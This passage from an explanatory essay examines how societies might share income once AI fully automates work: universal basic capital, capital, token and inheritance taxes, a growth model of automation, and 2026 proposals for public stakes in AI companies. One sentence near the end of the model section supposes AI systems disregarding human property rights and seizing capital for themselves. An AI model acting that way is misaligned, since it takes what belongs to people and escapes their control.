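Alaska's legislators reduced the dividend without taking anything that anyone legally owned. Under UBC, a government that wanted the money would have to tax or seize people's own shares, which is harder to do unnoticed. The owners would also keep receiving dividends if the company moved abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe one design, by Garman, in which large firms give part of their stock to a public fund, which issues every citizen an equal number of "supershares".

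People would have to keep their shares for this to work. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for quick cash, and a few buyers built up large holdings. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings. But then a family couldn't sell its shares to pay for an operation, so it would still need some savings or public support.

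A simpler alternative is to pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want to. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might provide capital instead. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Spreading ownership widely also prevents a few people from owning most of the self-replicating drones, which would let them dominate their neighbours. And a large fund can make investments that small investors can't, such as buying into private companies. This favours one state fund over millions of separate accounts, although a government could also raid a single fund more easily.

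Off switches would give citizens the most control. If each citizen owned a delivery robot and could turn it off, a few million people could halt deliveries when the government stopped counting votes, much as drivers can by going on strike. Trammell and Ho include the proposal mainly to show how far such control could go. They concede that it might sound cartoonish, and that devices able to destroy vital equipment would be immensely risky. A hacker could use them to black out hospitals, and a ruler who expected trouble could build new machines without switches.

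*Capital in the 22nd Century* makes the related argument that people might keep political power after their labour is no longer needed, because they could still cause destruction. Trammell and Patel hope for a system that spreads enough destructive power to give everyone a say, but not enough to ruin the world. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. If ordinary people did have this destructive power, the state would have a reason to keep fewer of them or control them more tightly. A right to switch off particular machines avoids some of this danger, because it threatens the owners' income rather than their lives.

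### Which policies survive full automation

Growiec and colleagues compare these schemes in a model in which machines need instructions. A lorry is useless without a driver, and the driver can be a person or a piece of software. Output therefore depends on physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and on the thinking that directs it, S:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S combines human thinking H and artificial intelligence AI:

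S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The exponents θ and ω work like r in the earlier formula for capital and labour, so a negative value means that each input needs the other. θ is always negative, because lorries need drivers and drivers need lorries. ω depends on how good AI is, and gives three scenarios:

- AI remains a tool (ω is negative). Human thinking stays scarce, so workers keep a stable share of income and AI software's share eventually falls towards zero.
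- AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Inequality rises by more and for longer, then falls back as people earn high wages in the tasks that remain.
- AI can do every essential task (ω is between 0 and 1). The shares of both workers and AI software fall towards zero, and physical capital's share rises towards 100%.

Because AI software is easy to copy, its share of national income falls even when it does all the thinking. Once there are more software drivers than lorries, for example, the lorries' owners collect the income. Taxes on the use of AI software, known as token taxes, would therefore raise less and less. Suppose software's share falls from 20% to 1% while physical capital's share rises from 50% to 98%. The revenue from a 50% tax on software income would fall from 10% of national income to 0.5%, while the revenue from a 20% tax on income from capital would rise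 from 10% to nearly 20%.

| Policy | Effect on who owns capital | Long-run effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Ownership becomes more equal | Falls |
| Capital or computing tax that pays for UBI | None | Falls |
| Permits to build robots or computers, with the revenue paid out as UBI | None | Falls |
| Energy or land tax that pays for UBI | None | Falls, but less reliably |
| Consumption tax that pays for UBI | None | Falls, but less reliably |
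| Token tax that pays for UBI | None | No lasting change |

The effects are much the same under partial and full automation, but the choice matters more under full automation, when wages no longer support anyone. The permits come from *AI 2040*, a scenario in which countries cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits because companies would have to buy them before building.

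UBC does best in this comparison partly because its payments grow with the economy. If a government set a UBI at $12,000 when that was 13% of output per person, and output then grew by 20% a year, the payment would fall to 2% of output per person after ten years. The government could set the UBI as a percentage of output instead, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against that.

The model predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, and it leaves out how owners might respond by saving less or hiding their wealth. It also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could restrict access to its software and charge far more than a copy costs. Software income might then stay high for years, and a token tax or a tax on that company's profits would work better than the table implies. None of these policies would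 help if AI systems disregarded human property rights and took the capital for themselves.

### Taxing capital that can leave

UBI and basic services need new revenue every year, and under full automation nearly all of it would have to come from owners of capital, who can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel illustrate how quickly owners could shift their investment with the example of an investor who has $100 in each of two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country.

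At a 5% return, the $200 earns $10 in the first year, and the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. The gap grows faster if machines wear out quickly. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year and the owner doesn't replace them, $100 of chips in the high-tax country shrinks to $49 in two years.

Full automation also removes one reason for companies to stay in a country that taxes them. A company that needs skilled engineers has to go where they live, but a robot factory could work in an empty desert, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space. Governments could agree on a common tax rate and punish havens that undercut it. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking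 secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland was much smaller than the United States, but if capital could multiply without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, but expect it to slow growth more than such taxes do today. If owners reinvest a 20% annual return, their capital grows about 38-fold in twenty years. If a tax takes a quarter of that return each year, their capital grows about 16-fold. Everyone could still be better off than now, and a government would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work.

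Other taxes avoid some of these problems:

- Large inheritances are a promising target, because around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing it discourages saving less than taxing the living does, and the state could use some of the revenue to give every baby a starting sum.
- A flat tax on consumption doesn't penalise saving, but it leaves ownership as concentrated as before. An owner who earns $10 million and spends $1 million would pay a 20% tax on only a tenth of that income. If rates vary over time, the rich can wait for a low one.
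- Land and minerals can't escape abroad, but taking all the income from them would raise only about $5 trillion a year, or $625 per person, and nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded the rent.

A government could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but one earning 20% would still grow from $1 billion to about $4 billion in ten years. A higher minimum for rich individuals, with the state confiscating any shortfall, would stop heavy savers from pulling ahead. The rich might avoid the rule by "spending" on research that made them richer. For people with little wealth, Trammell and Patel suggest a maximum instead, so that they don't use up assets they could never earn back.

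Schemes that acquire shares once depend less on successfully taxing capital every year. Garman also proposes basing each company's contribution to a UBC fund on its domestic sales, so a firm couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. It would have to stop selling to the country's customers, which would lose it revenue as long as those customers still have money.

### What governments and AI companies have put forward

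The United States has adopted a very small version of universal basic capital. Under a tax law signed in July 2025, every American child born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 in an account that holds American shares, and generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. If the shares return 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. At 20% a year, it would grow to about $26,600, enough to live on for a couple of years without pay but not for a lifetime.

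AI companies have proposed larger schemes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, even those with no investments. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, dismisses the document as promotion by a company facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. This criticism is a good reason to judge OpenAI by the shares it actually gives up.

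In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in the leading AI companies and called such a partnership "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

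A 5% stake would not replace many wages. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, it would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% a year could send everyone $11 a year. The stake could also distort regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest. A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic would profit from approving OpenAI's models faster. Norway's approach of buying a little of every company reduces this problem, because the fund gains much less from helping one company beat another.

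Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a far larger stake. A bill he introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports a threshold of $200 million in yearly sales. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

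The companies may not be able to pay such a dividend yet. A 5% dividend from a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $75 billion a year, and a company that spends heavily on chips and data centres may have much less profit than that to pay out. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would then own less of the future profits. Paying everyone $12,000 a year at 5% would take a fund of about $82 trillion, nearly twelve times the size of the one Sanders proposes. Sanders says the companies would bear any losses, but if their share prices fell, the public's half would lose value too.

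Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the oil industry that funded Norway's and Alaska's funds. Oil stays in the ground while politicians debate what to do with it, but researchers can leave, and investors who expect another 50% tax may start their next company abroad. But if a state waits until AI has proved its value, the owners may be too powerful to tax.

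The bill would also give seven commissioners a good deal of power. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the influence this would give them over the industry and beyond. Dividing the shares among citizens, at about $20,000 each, would avoid this concentration of power. But few people with a holding that small study company proposals before voting, so executives might face less resistance from them than from the commission.
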